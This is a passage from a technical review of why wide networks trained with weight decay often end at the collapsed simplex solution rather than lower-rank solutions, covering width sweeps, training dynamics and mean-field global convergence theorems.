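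Súkeník and colleagues also report that a higher learning rate leads to lower rank. But the learning-rate sweep they plot comes from an image classifier, where the trend was less clear than for weight decay. If the trend also holds in the simplified model, gradient flow, with its infinitely small steps, would end in collapse more often than training with a learning rate of 0.5.

### Wider networks collapse more often

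To test the effect of width, Súkeník and colleagues trained the model with four layers and ten classes five times at each width and recorded how often it ended at the collapsed solution. Narrow networks were much more likely to find low-rank solutions, and the probability of collapse rose with width. The paper plots the probabilities but describes only the trend in the text.

From this trend they concluded that, "surprisingly", a larger width leads to a larger loss, because low-rank solutions have a smaller loss than collapse. They wrote that, at least in the deep unconstrained features model, "the infinite-width limit prevents gradient descent from finding a globally optimal solution", and that training reaches suboptimal solutions "with increasingly high probability".

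The sweep measured how often the model collapsed. The statement about the loss follows from that frequency and the losses of the two kinds of solution. Widening the network raises the average regularised loss by making more runs collapse, so further widening cannot raise it once every run collapses.

Garrod and Keating found the same trend in a different version of the model, with linear layers, cross-entropy loss and only two weight layers. They used ten classes, five examples per class, λ = 2^(−10) and a learning rate of 0.5. At a width of 70, one run with these settings ended at the collapsed solution and another at the paired solution. The formulas for the two solutions give regularised losses of about 0.091 for the collapsed solution and 0.080 for the paired one.

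Garrod and Keating then varied the width, with ten runs at each value. Collapse was unlikely in narrow networks but became more likely as the width grew, and the average rank also rose. Some runs ended between the two solutions, with some classes arranged as a smaller simplex and the rest in pairs. For example, four classes in a tetrahedron and six in three pairs use six dimensions, one more than the paired solution and three fewer than collapse. When they instead kept the width at 70 and lowered λ, collapse also tended to become more frequent.

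Garrod and Keating's comparison between widths is fair because they kept λ fixed and the model doesn't divide its output by the width. A higher average loss in their wider networks must therefore come from training.

The effect on rank also occurs without weight decay. Garrod and colleagues trained the linear model without it, using three weight layers, ten classes and five runs at each width, and the effective rank of the scores again rose with width. Without weight decay, the training loss has no minimum at finite weights, so this experiment cannot show that wide networks fail to reach one. Low-rank solutions were still common at a width of 100, ten times the number of classes. One example run at that width ended with an effective rank of 8.9, which is close to collapse, and another ended with 4.3.

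The three width sweeps differ in most of their settings, and several of these settings are missing from the papers:

| | Súkeník and colleagues | Garrod and Keating | Garrod and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | ReLU | linear | linear |
| Fit term | squared error | cross-entropy | cross-entropy |
| Weight layers L | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Classes K | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| λ | not stated | 2^(−10) | 0 |
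| Learning rate | not stated | 0.5 | not stated |
| Runs per width | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Training steps | not stated | not stated | 200,000 |

### Five or ten runs per width

With five runs, the measured frequency of collapse can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent. Even if all five runs at some width collapse, the true probability may be well below 100 per cent. A network that collapses 55 per cent of the time will still collapse in all five runs about 5 per cent of the time, so five collapses out of five give 95 per cent confidence only that the probability is above about 55 per cent. Ten out of ten would raise that bound to about 74 per cent, and 59 out of 59 would raise it to 95 per cent.

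The error bars in Súkeník and colleagues' graph can make the results look more precise than they are. They show one standard deviation, which is zero when all five runs have the same outcome, so they disappear at the widths where the probability seems to reach 0 or 1.

Differences between two widths are also hard to establish unless they are large. Suppose two of five runs collapse at one width and all five collapse at another. If the true probability of collapse were the same at both widths, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. If none of the five runs collapsed at the first width, the figure would be 0.4 per cent. The direction of the trend is more certain than any single point, since it appears across a range of widths and in three versions of the model. It is much less certain how close the probability comes to 1.

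### Starting weights and learning rate

Anyone who widens a network has to choose how the size of the random starting weights changes with the width d. One option is to keep the typical size of each weight constant. Another, common in practice, is to shrink it in proportion to 1/√d, so that each layer roughly preserves the length of the vectors passing through it.

The choice strongly affects the scores at the start of training. If the typical weight stays constant, the scores grow like d^(L/2), so in a model with four weight layers, a fourfold increase in width multiplies them by 16. If the weights shrink like 1/√d, the same increase halves the scores.

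Garrod and colleagues showed that larger starting values can by themselves raise the final rank, in a version of the model with three weight layers, no weight decay and specially structured starting weights. If the width sweeps kept the typical weight size constant, initialisation scale could explain part of the apparent effect of width. If they shrank the weights in proportion to 1/√d, the smaller starting scores should have favoured low rank, and the rise in collapse would have happened despite them.

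Neither Súkeník and colleagues nor Garrod and Keating state which initialisation rule they used. Garrod and Keating say they did not explore how initialisation or the choice of optimiser affects the outcome. Garrod and colleagues report using the 1/√d rule for their measurements of early training, but do not state how they set the starting weights for the runs that produced the final ranks.

The learning rate, which Garrod and Keating kept at 0.5 throughout, raises a similar problem. A formula that Garrod and colleagues derived for wide networks implies that, under the 1/√d rule, the scores initially change at a speed that does not depend on width, so a fixed learning rate has much the same effect at every width. With constant weights, the speed grows like d^L, so each doubling of the width would quadruple it in Garrod and Keating's two-layer model. The steps would become effectively larger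 in wider networks, which should favour low rank if the learning-rate effect holds in this model, while the larger starting scores would favour high rank. Separating these influences from the effect of width would take experiments that vary each on its own.

The scaling rules also determine what "the infinite-width limit" means. The weights of an infinitely wide network barely move during training under some scalings and move a great deal under others. If a paper doesn't state the scaling used in a sweep, readers can't tell which of these limits the networks approach.

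### Whether training had finished

A run that stops too early may look collapsed even though it would later have reached a better solution. Súkeník and colleagues trained a model with seven layers and 15 classes for 200,000 steps. One of the later layers then had three large singular values and several small ones, and they were unsure whether longer training would remove the small ones.

Weight decay alone would have removed the small singular values long before this point. With λ = 0.0025 and a learning rate of 0.5, each step multiplies a weight that gets no gradient from the fit term by 0.99875, which shrinks it by a factor of about e^250 over 200,000 steps. The fit term must therefore have been sustaining the small singular values, either because the final solution needs them or because training was still crossing a nearly flat region.

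Weight decay should not take long to remove unused weights in a wide network either. Under the 1/√d rule, the squared starting weights in a square matrix add up to about d, so a network of width 1,000 starts with far more weight than any good solution needs. But at λ = 0.004 and a learning rate of 0.5, weight decay shrinks the sum of the squares of unused weights a thousandfold in about 1,700 steps.

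The more serious possibility is that the collapsed solution is a saddle, and that wide networks were still slowly escaping it when training stopped. Garrod and Keating point out that Súkeník and colleagues did not analyse whether the collapsed and low-rank solutions of the ReLU model are local minima. A saddle is less likely to be the explanation in the linear model, because Garrod and Keating proved that, at small λ, some collapsed solutions have no direction in which the regularised loss curves downwards. Repeating the sweeps with much longer runs would show whether collapse remains as frequent.

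Without weight decay, the weights keep growing indefinitely, and their direction converges only at a rate of about 1/log t, where t is the training time. The effective ranks that Garrod and colleagues measured after 200,000 steps may therefore still have been changing.

### From finite widths to infinite width

Every network in these experiments had a finite width. As the width grows without bound, the frequency of collapse might approach 1 or level off below it. The frequency might also depend on the width relative to the number of classes or training examples, in which case a larger dataset would shift the whole curve. These possibilities can look the same over a limited range of widths, and none of the three sweeps comes with a proof of what happens beyond that range.

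The order in which training time and width go to infinity also matters. One can train each finite network until it stops changing and then see how the final results change as the width grows, or make the network infinitely wide first and then train it. If wider networks took longer and longer to leave the neighbourhood of collapse, each finite network might eventually escape while the infinite one never did. An experiment with a fixed number of steps cannot distinguish such a slow escape from permanent collapse.

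In the main experiment at width 30, the ten runs ended at ranks from five to eight. Unless these solutions tied exactly in regularised loss, at least some of these narrower networks also missed the global optimum, although the word "prevents" suggests otherwise. The width sweep counts any run that avoids collapse as a low-rank solution, even if a better one exists. It can therefore show that wide networks collapse more often, but not how often gradient descent finds the global minimum at any width.

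## Theory of why wide networks settle on the costlier solution

In the width sweeps, wider networks reach the collapsed solution more often, and gradient descent stays there even though a better solution exists. Theorems about the linear model largely explain why it stays. A count of the solutions of each kind and an analysis of the very start of training only partly explain the effect of width.

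### A stable point with a higher regularised loss

Garrod and Keating worked out where the gradient is zero among the collapsed solutions of the linear model with cross-entropy. Let α again be the amount by which the correct score exceeds each of the others. The gradient is zero when

λ·n^(1/(L+1)) = α^((L−1)/(L+1)) / (K − 1 + e^α)

With two or more weight layers, the right-hand side is zero at α = 0, rises to a single peak and then falls towards zero, so two values of α satisfy the equation when λ is small. The smaller value belongs to a solution with nearly zero scores and a high regularised loss. The larger value grows without limit as λ shrinks, and the regularised loss of its solution approaches zero. For ten classes, five examples per class and L = 2, both solutions exist when λ is below about 0.05. At λ = 2^(−10), the value in Garrod and Keating's width sweep, the larger α is about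 7.0, and the network gives the correct class a probability of about 99 per cent.

At the larger α, once λ is small enough, their theorem shows that the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has no negative eigenvalues at some collapsed solutions, so the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction. Each of these solutions is either a local minimum or a degenerate saddle, where some direction is flat to second order but leads down at higher order. Gradient descent has difficulty leaving either.

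The stability of the collapsed solution depends on two opposing effects. Suppose two of its singular values change from 7 and 7 to 8 and 6. With L = 2, the penalty depends on the sum of s^(2/3), which falls from 7.32 to 7.30, so making the singular values unequal lowers the penalty. But it also makes some leads shorter than others, which worsens the fit. The fit term depends on a sum of terms like e^(−α), and two leads of 7 contribute 0.0018 to that sum, while leads of 8 and 6 contribute 0.0028.

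Comparing the two curvatures shows that the collapsed solution is a local minimum if α is greater than K(L−1)/(L+1) and a saddle if α is smaller. This threshold follows from the formula for R in terms of the score matrix and is not part of Garrod and Keating's theorem. For ten classes and L = 2, it is 3.3. With five examples per class, α drops below 3.3 when λ exceeds about 0.024, so the λ of about 0.001 in the width sweep is well inside the stable range. The threshold may also help to explain why very strong weight decay never led to collapse in Súkeník and colleagues' experiments, although their model used ReLUs and squared error.

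The width d does not appear in any of these formulas. The collapsed solution is as stable in a network of width 10 as in one of width 10,000, so its stability cannot explain why wide networks end there more often.

### Counting the solutions of each kind

Garrod and Keating's explanation for the effect of width starts from the observation that many settings of the weights produce the same scores. A solution of rank r uses r perpendicular directions in each hidden layer. These can be any r perpendicular directions, as long as the matrices on either side of the layer use the same ones, and a wider layer offers more choices. The settings that produce a given score matrix therefore form a continuous set, whose dimension is the number of independent ways to move within it.

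For the collapsed solution, their proof puts the dimension at

L·((K−1)d − (K−1)²)

For another solution of rank r, they put the dimension of the set between L(rd − r²) and L(rd − r(r+1)/2), depending on how many singular values are equal. Adding one neuron to every hidden layer adds K−1 dimensions per layer to the collapsed set and r to the other. As d grows, the ratio of the collapsed set's dimension to the other's therefore approaches (K−1)/r. With ten classes, this is 9/5 = 1.8 when the other solution is the paired one, which has rank 5.

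The count for the collapsed solution appears to be too low. It leaves out rotations within the r-dimensional space when the singular values are equal, on the grounds that they do not change the weights, but these rotations do change the weight matrices on both sides of a hidden layer while preserving their product. With L = 1, K = 3 and d = 3, the formula gives two dimensions, but a layer of three neurons can be rotated in three independent ways that each change the weights and keep the same scores. Including these rotations gives L(rd − r(r+1)/2) for every solution of rank r.

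The correction doesn't change the limit of 1.8, but it makes a large difference in narrow networks. The table shows the dimension of the collapsed set divided by the dimension of the paired set, for ten classes.

| Width d | Published count | With all rotations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 1.29 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| 30 | 1.51 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.72 | 1.76 |
| Limit | 1.80 | 1.80 |

According to the published theorem, the ratio starts below 1 and passes 1 as the network widens, which would fit a change from low rank to collapse. With all rotations included, the collapsed set is already larger at a width of 10, and the ratio still rises with width, but much less.

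Garrod and Keating also compared how flat the regularised loss is around the two solutions. Flatness is a common explanation for why training reaches one solution rather than another, because noise or large steps can push gradient descent out of a narrow minimum. They assessed flatness using three standard measures of the Hessian's size. As λ goes to zero, the Hessians of the collapsed and paired solutions both shrink in proportion to λ·log(1/λ), and the ratio of their sizes approaches a constant. Weakening the weight decay therefore doesn't make one solution keep getting flatter relative to the other. The leading terms of both Hessians also don't depend on the width, so flatness is unlikely to explain the sweeps.

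From this they drew what they call a heuristic explanation. If the solutions are about equally flat and, at small λ, almost equally good, training should usually end at the most plentiful kind.

### Why a larger set need not attract more runs

The best argument for counting is geometric. If each set of solutions is surrounded by a tube of the same small radius, the tube around the set with more dimensions has far more volume. If gradient descent ended at whichever set's tube contained the starting point, it would almost always end at the set with more dimensions.

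But a solution's basin of attraction, the region from which gradient descent reaches it, need not be a tube of fixed radius. Rain falling on a plain with a narrow ditch and a wide bowl mostly collects in the bowl, although the lowest part of the ditch is a line and the lowest part of the bowl is a single point. Both the collapsed and the low-rank solutions can have basins with the full dimension of the parameter space. For ten classes, five examples per class, L = 2 and d = 70, that is 9,100 dimensions, compared with about 1,200 for the set of collapsed solutions. The share of runs that end at each solution depends on where the boundaries between the basins lie, and the dimension count contains no information about those boundaries.

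A more specific problem with the count is that all its dimensions come from rotating the hidden layers, which doesn't change the regularised loss. Rotating the starting weights rotates the whole training run, which then ends at a rotated copy of the same solution. Gaussian initialisation makes every rotation of the starting weights equally likely. The extra dimensions therefore determine which copy of the collapsed solution a run reaches, and counting them doesn't help predict whether the run collapses.

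The count also leaves out how many separate sets there are. The collapsed arrangement treats all classes alike and has only one version at its best scale. Ten classes can form five pairs in 945 ways, each with its own score matrix and set of weights.

Garrod and Keating acknowledge that low-rank solutions still occur at widths where their ratio is above 1. They leave a rigorous link between the count and training to future work, but suspect that the outcome depends on whether the random initialization leads the scores to align with the simplex early in training. Testing that idea requires tracking gradient descent from initialization.

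### Following the singular values

Cross-entropy makes this difficult because the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, mixes all the classes together. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, avoid the problem by aligning the singular directions of the starting weights with a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular. The softmax preserves this structure in the scores, so gradient flow leaves the singular directions fixed and changes only the singular values. The method requires the number of classes to be a power of two.

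With four classes and one example per class, the scores have three singular values that matter, a₁, a₂ and a₃. The correct class's score leads the other three by (a₁ + a₂)/2, (a₁ + a₃)/2 and (a₂ + a₃)/2. If all three singular values are equal, the leads are equal too, and the solution is collapsed. If one is zero and the other two are equal, one lead is twice as large as the other two, and the four classes form a square, as in the paired solution.

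For a single weight layer without weight decay, the 2025 paper proved that gradient flow from such a start always converges to the collapsed solution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the singular values are from equal, falls throughout training. Other natural measures of distance can rise temporarily when there are eight or more classes. Some runs also stay near a saddle for a very long time because training slows exponentially as the scores grow.

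In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod and colleagues extended the method to deeper linear models. If the layers start balanced, each singular value a of the scores is a product of L + 1 equal factors s. The gradient for one factor is proportional to the product of the other L factors, which is s^L. A change in that factor changes the whole product by a further s^L. The growth rate is therefore proportional to s^(2L), or in terms of a,

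da/dt = (push from the fit term)·a^(2L/(L+1))

When the scores are close to zero, the probabilities are almost uniform and the push is almost the same for every singular value. A suitable choice of time unit then removes the push from the equation, which for L = 3 becomes da/dt = a^(3/2).

If two singular values start at 0.02 and 0.01, the larger initially grows by about 14 per cent per unit of time and the smaller by 10 per cent. When the larger reaches 0.1, the smaller is only about 0.027, so their ratio has risen from 2 to 3.7. With L = 1, the exponent is 1 and both would grow by the same percentage, apart from a small correction that slowly brings them together.

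Garrod and colleagues call this a "rich-get-richer" effect. In a simulation with 16 classes and L = 2, they started from random singular values summing to 0.001. Many became negligible relative to the largest before the scores grew large enough for the pushes to differ, and the run converged to a low-rank solution. They saw the same pattern with ordinary small random weights in a model with ten classes, three weight layers and a width of 100.

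### When equal singular values become stable

As the scores grow, the fit term starts to favour the smaller singular values, because they limit the shortest leads. Garrod and colleagues proved that the collapsed direction becomes stable once the singular values add up to more than

(K−1)(L−1)/(L+1)

in units where each one is divided by K√n. For L = 1 the threshold is zero. With eight classes and L = 3 it is 3.5, or 0.5 for each of the seven singular values. In terms of scores, the correct class must lead by 4, which corresponds to a probability of about 89 per cent. With 16 classes the necessary lead is 8 and the probability 99.5 per cent. A network can therefore fit its training examples well before collapse becomes stable.

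The necessary lead is K(L−1)/(L+1), the same threshold that separates stable from unstable collapsed solutions under weight decay. Weight decay shrinks all balanced singular values by the same percentage, so it does not directly change their ratios. It affects stability by limiting how large the leads can become.

Low-rank directions can also be stable above a threshold, so an early imbalance may become permanent. Garrod and colleagues examined starts where K/2 of the singular values have one size and the remaining K/2 − 1 have a smaller size. If the ratio of the larger size to the smaller exceeds

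(K/(K−2))^((L+1)/(L−1))

gradient flow ends at the paired solution, whatever the overall size of the scores. For 16 classes the ratio must exceed 1.49 when L = 2 and 1.31 when L = 3. In this family of starts with three weight layers, making about half the singular values a third larger than the others is therefore enough to rule out collapse.

Late in training, low-rank solutions still produce larger scores from matrices of the same size. For K = 10 and L = 3, with matrices of size 1 and one example per class, the collapsed score matrix is 0.41 times as large as the paired one, and its smallest lead is 0.012, compared with 0.020 for the paired one. But the collapsed solution remains a local optimum of the problem that gradient flow approaches, which is to achieve a given lead with the smallest weights, so gradient flow can end there without weight decay too.

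The low-rank solutions resemble softmax codes, the arrangements that separate classes as well as possible when a layer is too narrow for the simplex. In ten-layer models where training ended at rank 2, Garrod and colleagues always found the classes evenly spaced around a circle, as in the softmax code for two dimensions. In four-layer models that ended at rank r, the margins closely matched those of single-layer models of width r. Depth can therefore produce the arrangement that a narrow layer would force, even when every layer is wide enough for collapse.

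### How a wide random start favours collapse

If small differences between singular values decide the outcome, their initial size matters. Garrod and colleagues proved a theorem that partly answers how large they are in wide networks. They draw each starting weight and feature from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance ε²/d, where ε sets the initialisation scale.

Number the matrices in the chain from 0, the free features, to L, the last weight matrix. Let A_l be the product of all the matrices after number l and B_l the product of all those before it. (An empty product is the identity matrix.) Let Y be the targets and P the current probabilities. Without weight decay, gradient flow changes the scores Z at the rate

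dZ/dt = Σ A_l A_lᵀ (Y − P) B_lᵀ B_l, summed over l = 0, …, L

The middle factor, Y − P, is the change in the scores that would reduce the fit term fastest if one could adjust them directly. The factors on either side distort that change because examples and classes share weights.

In a wide random network this distortion disappears. Each entry of B_lᵀB_l is the inner product of the vectors that two examples produce at the same layer. High-dimensional Gaussian vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular to each other, so B_lᵀB_l is close to ε^(2l) times the identity. Similarly, A_l A_lᵀ is close to ε^(2(L−l)) times the identity. Each of the L + 1 terms is then close to ε^(2L)(Y − P).

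When the starting scores are close to zero, every class has a probability of about 1/K. For an example from one of ten classes, Y − P is therefore 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for each of the others. Over all the classes, these numbers form the simplex of the collapsed solution. In the joint limit of infinite width and vanishing initialisation scale, dZ/dt approaches

(L + 1)·ε^(2L)·(simplex)

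so the scores first move straight towards the collapsed arrangement. The weights do not have to be extremely small for this, as long as the initial probabilities are nearly uniform.

The proof also shows how quickly the random differences shrink. In each layer, the inner product of two different vectors of length 1 fluctuates by about 1/√d, or 0.1 at a width of 100 and 0.05 at a width of 400. These errors add up over classes and examples. Based on the same variances, the relative error in the direction of dZ/dt is roughly √(N/d) for individual examples and √(K/d) for class averages. With ten classes of five examples each (K = 10, N = 50), a width of 100 gives about 0.7 and 0.3. If the class averages determine the final rank, the width should be compared with the number of classes. The theorem keeps the numbers of classes, examples and layers fixed while the width grows, so it doesn't cover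 datasets that grow along with the network.

Garrod and colleagues checked the prediction in a model with the same depth and number of classes as in their width sweep, with ε = 0.01. The initial direction of dZ/dt was closer to the simplex in wider networks, and so were the scores themselves once training had made them ten times as large. These results fit the rise in final rank with width, but they do not establish that early alignment causes the later collapse. A more direct test would add an imbalance to the starting weights of a wide network and check whether it ended at a lower rank.

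### From the first movement to the final solution

The theorem describes the direction of the scores at time zero, and the final solution depends on what happens to the remaining imbalance. For nearly equal singular values, Garrod and colleagues' equations imply that the relative differences grow in proportion to

μ^((L−1)/(L+1))·e^(−μ)

where μ is the average singular value in the units of their threshold. With L = 3, an increase in μ from 0.01 to 0.5 enlarges the differences about fourfold. If μ starts at 0.0001, they grow about 43-fold, and an imbalance of 1 per cent is no longer small when collapse becomes stable.

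Widening the network reduces the initial imbalance, while shrinking the starting weights lets that imbalance grow more. The theorem's two limits therefore have opposite effects on the final solution, although both bring the initial direction closer to the simplex. If the formula also holds roughly for random starts, a network would end at collapse if its width grows quickly enough as the initialisation scale shrinks, but could still end at low rank if its width grows too slowly. The theorem covers only the initial direction, so it cannot distinguish between these cases.

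Its approximation also stops holding once the network has learned something. With ε = 1, the feature vectors and the rows of the last weight matrix initially have lengths of about 1, and each feature vector is nearly perpendicular to each row. They have to line up substantially to produce a lead of 1. By then the learned part of the weights is about as large as the random part, and the products of the weight matrices with their transposes are no longer close to the identity.

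Weight decay barely affects the initial direction because its direct effect on the scores is proportional to the scores, which are still tiny. It matters much more over a full training run because it removes the random starting weights. A proof for networks with weight decay would have to show that the singular values remain nearly equal while the random weights disappear, and that the run then enters the basin of the collapsed solution. Garrod and Keating mention a 2024 result by Jacot and colleagues, in which they derive neural collapse in wide networks with a similar architecture, but note that it does not cover deep neural collapse or low-rank bias.

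Súkeník and colleagues' claim about infinite width concerns a model with ReLUs and squared error, which the width theorem does not cover. Under squared error, Y − Z replaces Y − P. When the scores are near zero, a wide linear network would therefore move them towards the targets Y, which again have the collapsed arrangement. With ReLUs, the vectors have non-negative entries, so those of different examples are not perpendicular. In a wide random layer, however, the angle between them is nearly the same for every pair, so no class is closer to one class than to another.

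This symmetry may explain the effect of width regardless of the model's details. In a low-rank solution, some pairs of classes are related differently from others, for example because two classes lie at opposite ends of an axis. The regularised loss is symmetric across classes, so gradient flow cannot introduce such a difference if the starting weights contain none. In a finite network, the random starting weights always contain small differences between classes. If these differences vanish in the infinite-width limit, both at the start and at every later time, gradient flow in an infinitely wide network cannot select one of the 945 ways to pair ten classes.

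For a large but finite width, the outcome depends on whether the collapsed solution is stable. If weight decay is weak enough to make it a local minimum, small differences shrink near it and the network stays there. Strong enough weight decay makes it a saddle, and the differences grow exponentially. A starting difference of about 1/√d takes time proportional to log d to become large, so even a very wide network would leave the collapsed solution after moderately longer training.

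## Theorems in which infinite width reaches the global minimum

*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) proves that if gradient flow on an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer converges, it converges to a global minimum. The theorem allows weight decay. The symmetry argument suggests that an infinitely wide deep network may stay at the collapsed solution even when a better one exists. The theorem doesn't contradict this, because its proof uses a form of convexity that disappears when a network has more layers of trained weights.

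### A network as a distribution over neurons

In Chizat and Bach's setting, the output is an average over the m hidden neurons, and so is the penalty:

f(x) = (1/m)·Σ aⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x)

penalty = (1/m)·Σ (λ/2)(aⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖²)

The weights (aⱼ, wⱼ) of each neuron are a point in space, so a network of m neurons is a cloud of m points. The distribution of these points determines both the output and the penalty, regardless of the order of the neurons. As m grows, the cloud can approach a continuous distribution, a limit called the mean-field regime.

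Dividing every weight by √m turns the averages in both formulas into ordinary sums, with the same λ at every width, so the averages are only a choice of units. Chizat and Bach also multiply the gradient by m, but this factor cancels in the new units. Their theorem therefore applies to ordinary gradient flow on the ordinary regularised loss, starting from weights of typical size 1/√m in both layers.

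The regularised loss is convex in the distribution of neuron weights, though not in the weights themselves. Take a network with one input and two neurons, whose weights (a, w) are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). It computes x/2. Swapping the two neurons gives a second network that computes the same function. Averaging the weights of the two networks gives two neurons with zero weights, so the output is 0. Mixing their distributions instead leaves half of the neurons at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), so the output is still x/2.

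A mixture of two distributions has a function and a penalty that are the same mixture of the two originals. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the output, so the mixture's regularised loss is at most the average of the two regularised losses, weighted in the same proportions. If training could move freely between distributions, there would therefore be no spurious local minima.

Gradient flow moves each neuron along a continuous path, so it cannot remove neurons from one place and create them in another. It can therefore stop at distributions of neurons that are not global minima, and the rest of the proof has to rule these out.

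### How a missing neuron would grow

The proof considers what would happen if one added a tiny amount of a new neuron to the network. With squared error averaged over n examples, let rᵢ be the current output minus the target on example i. For an input direction u of length 1, define

c(u) = (1/n)·Σ rᵢ·max(0, u·xᵢ)

The quantity c(u) measures how strongly a neuron pointing in direction u would respond to the remaining errors. Adding a balanced neuron with output weight ±s and input weights s·u changes the fit term in proportion to ±s²·c(u) and the penalty in proportion to s²·λ. If the output weight has the right sign, adding the neuron lowers the regularised loss exactly when |c(u)| is greater than λ.

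At a global minimum, no direction passes this test. At other stationary points of gradient flow, some directions may pass it. Gradient flow still stops there because the existing neurons have zero gradient and there are no neurons in the passing directions to start growing.

If a helpful neuron is present, it grows, even if it starts very small. A balanced neuron with the right sign and direction u grows at the relative rate |c(u)| − λ. With |c(u)| = 0.06 and λ = 0.01, its weights grow by 5 per cent per unit of time. If c(u) stays the same, they double about every 14 units and become a million times larger in about 280.

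Suppose gradient flow converges to a distribution for which adding neurons in some directions would still lower the objective. Near the end of training, neurons in a suitable region around these directions cannot leave, because the flow points inwards at the region's edge. The sum of their squared weights grows exponentially, which contradicts the assumed convergence.

The argument works only if some neurons are in that region, wherever it lies. A network of finite width can leave gaps between its neurons, but an infinitely wide one can start with neurons in every direction. Gradient flow preserves this coverage because it moves the directions continuously and reversibly, so no gap can open.

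If the theorem's conditions hold, the regularised loss of these networks approaches the global minimum whether the width or the training time goes to infinity first. But Bach and Chizat (2021) point out in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* that the theorem gives no useful estimate of how many neurons a finite network needs.

Bach and Chizat also describe a related result without weight decay, for two classes and a fit term equivalent to cross-entropy. The weights then grow without limit, but if the normalised output converges, it converges to the function that separates the classes by a given margin with the smallest variation norm. For ReLU networks, this norm is the lasso-type penalty on the output weights that is equivalent to weight decay. Implicit regularisation in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer therefore favours the same function as the global minimum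 under very weak weight decay. In the deep linear model, by contrast, gradient flow can end at collapse even though a low-rank solution achieves the same margin with smaller weights.

### The conditions of the theorem

Chizat and Bach's theorem requires a neuron's output and penalty to scale in the same way. For example, doubling all the weights of a ReLU neuron quadruples both its output and its weight decay penalty. Sigmoid neurons, which replace the ReLU with a smooth S-shaped function, do not have this property. A version of the theorem covers them, but it requires a penalty proportional to the absolute value of the output weight, so it does not apply to ordinary weight decay.

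The starting neurons must also surround the origin, meaning that every path from a small sphere around it to a larger one passes through the starting distribution. A uniform distribution over a sphere satisfies this. A further technical condition excludes certain irregular functions, which Chizat and Bach consider unimportant in practice.

The theorem assumes that gradient flow converges. Chizat and Bach think it is unlikely not to, but could not rule this out. This gap has limited importance here because a wide network stuck at a worse solution would have converged, and so would still contradict the theorem.

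A more serious restriction is that the theorem requires a neuron's output to change smoothly with its weights. ReLU neurons don't meet this requirement because the slope of the ReLU jumps at zero. Chizat and Bach avoid the problem by writing each input weight as θ|θ|, where θ is trainable, and fixing the output weight at 1 or −1. Weight decay on θ then penalises the sum of the absolute input weights instead of their Euclidean length. This network can compute the same functions as an ordinary ReLU network, but the penalty may rank them differently.

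*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) treats the ordinary ReLU. A neuron with zero input weights and a nonzero output weight is difficult to handle because an arbitrarily small change in its input weights can change the gradient abruptly. Wojtowytsch excludes this case by starting every neuron with an output weight no larger in magnitude than the length of its input weight vector, bias included. This remains true throughout training because the difference between the two magnitudes never changes sign.

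The theorem also requires the data to be spread out smoothly, without concentrating on or near a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. A finite training set does not meet this condition, so the theorem applies to the average error over a continuous population of inputs.

In exchange, Wojtowytsch does not have to assume that the distribution of neurons converges. The error approaches its lowest possible value if and only if the quantity that determines how neurons move converges. This equivalence requires another regularity condition, which Wojtowytsch verified for two-dimensional inputs but found may fail in eight or more dimensions. The main theorem does not include weight decay, although the lemmas showing that the flow exists and that neurons remain in every direction allow it.

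Chizat and Bach's theorem therefore covers weight decay but not the ordinary ReLU, while Wojtowytsch's covers the ordinary ReLU without weight decay. The growth argument works the same way in both, so a wide one-hidden-layer ReLU network with weight decay probably behaves similarly, but neither theorem proves this for a finite training set.

### One layer after the free features

The unconstrained features model with a single weight layer has the structure that Chizat and Bach's theorem requires. Its output WH is a sum over neurons, with neuron j contributing column j of W times row j of H. No two neurons share a weight. Doubling a neuron's weights quadruples both its output and its penalty, and both are smooth because the model has no ReLU. Starting weights of size 1/√d put the model in the mean-field regime. If the starting neurons are suitably spread out and gradient flow converges, the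 limit is a global minimum.

As a function of the score matrix, the penalty is λ times the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which is convex and makes collapse optimal for L = 1. This model has no spurious local minima, so infinite width is not needed to reach the global minimum.

With another weight matrix, as in W₂W₁H, the output is no longer a sum of separate contributions from neurons with their own weights, because each entry of W₁ connects a neuron in the feature layer to one in the next layer.

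Training even one number after an infinitely wide layer removes the convexity. For example, let h be the average of the layer's neuron outputs, and let the network multiply h by a trained number W. A network with W = 1 and h = 1 outputs 1, and so does a network with W = −1 and h = −1. A network that takes half of its neurons from each has h = 0, so it outputs 0 for every value of W.

Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, studied a network of this type but replaced the number W with a matrix and added random noise to the training of the wide layer. The objective (the regularised loss plus a term for the noise) is strongly convex in the distribution of neurons and has a unique minimum if the matrix stays fixed, but it is no longer convex if training also changes the matrix.

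Adding a second weight layer also makes the penalty on the score matrix nonconvex, so a mixture of two low-rank solutions can have a larger penalty than either one.

Giving each neuron in the last hidden layer its own copy of all the earlier layers would restore the sum over neurons. Wojtowytsch notes that some of Chizat and Bach's results apply to such networks when the neurons are smooth. But weight decay then causes another problem, because a copy's output and its penalty scale differently. If each copy is a chain of three weights, doubling all three weights multiplies the output by eight but the penalty by only four.

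A balanced chain with three weights of size s grows at the relative rate c·s − λ, where c measures how much its output would help. With c = 0.06 and λ = 0.01 as before, a chain with weights below 1/6 shrinks towards zero, even though a larger chain would lower the regularised loss. The proof for two weights relied on the relative growth rate not depending on size, which meant that even a tiny amount of a helpful neuron was enough.

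Wide deep networks may still reach the global minimum even though the proof no longer applies to them. In the linear features model, however, adding a second weight layer also allows the collapsed solution to be stable without being optimal. Chizat and Bach's theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt the results of the width sweeps with two or more weight layers.

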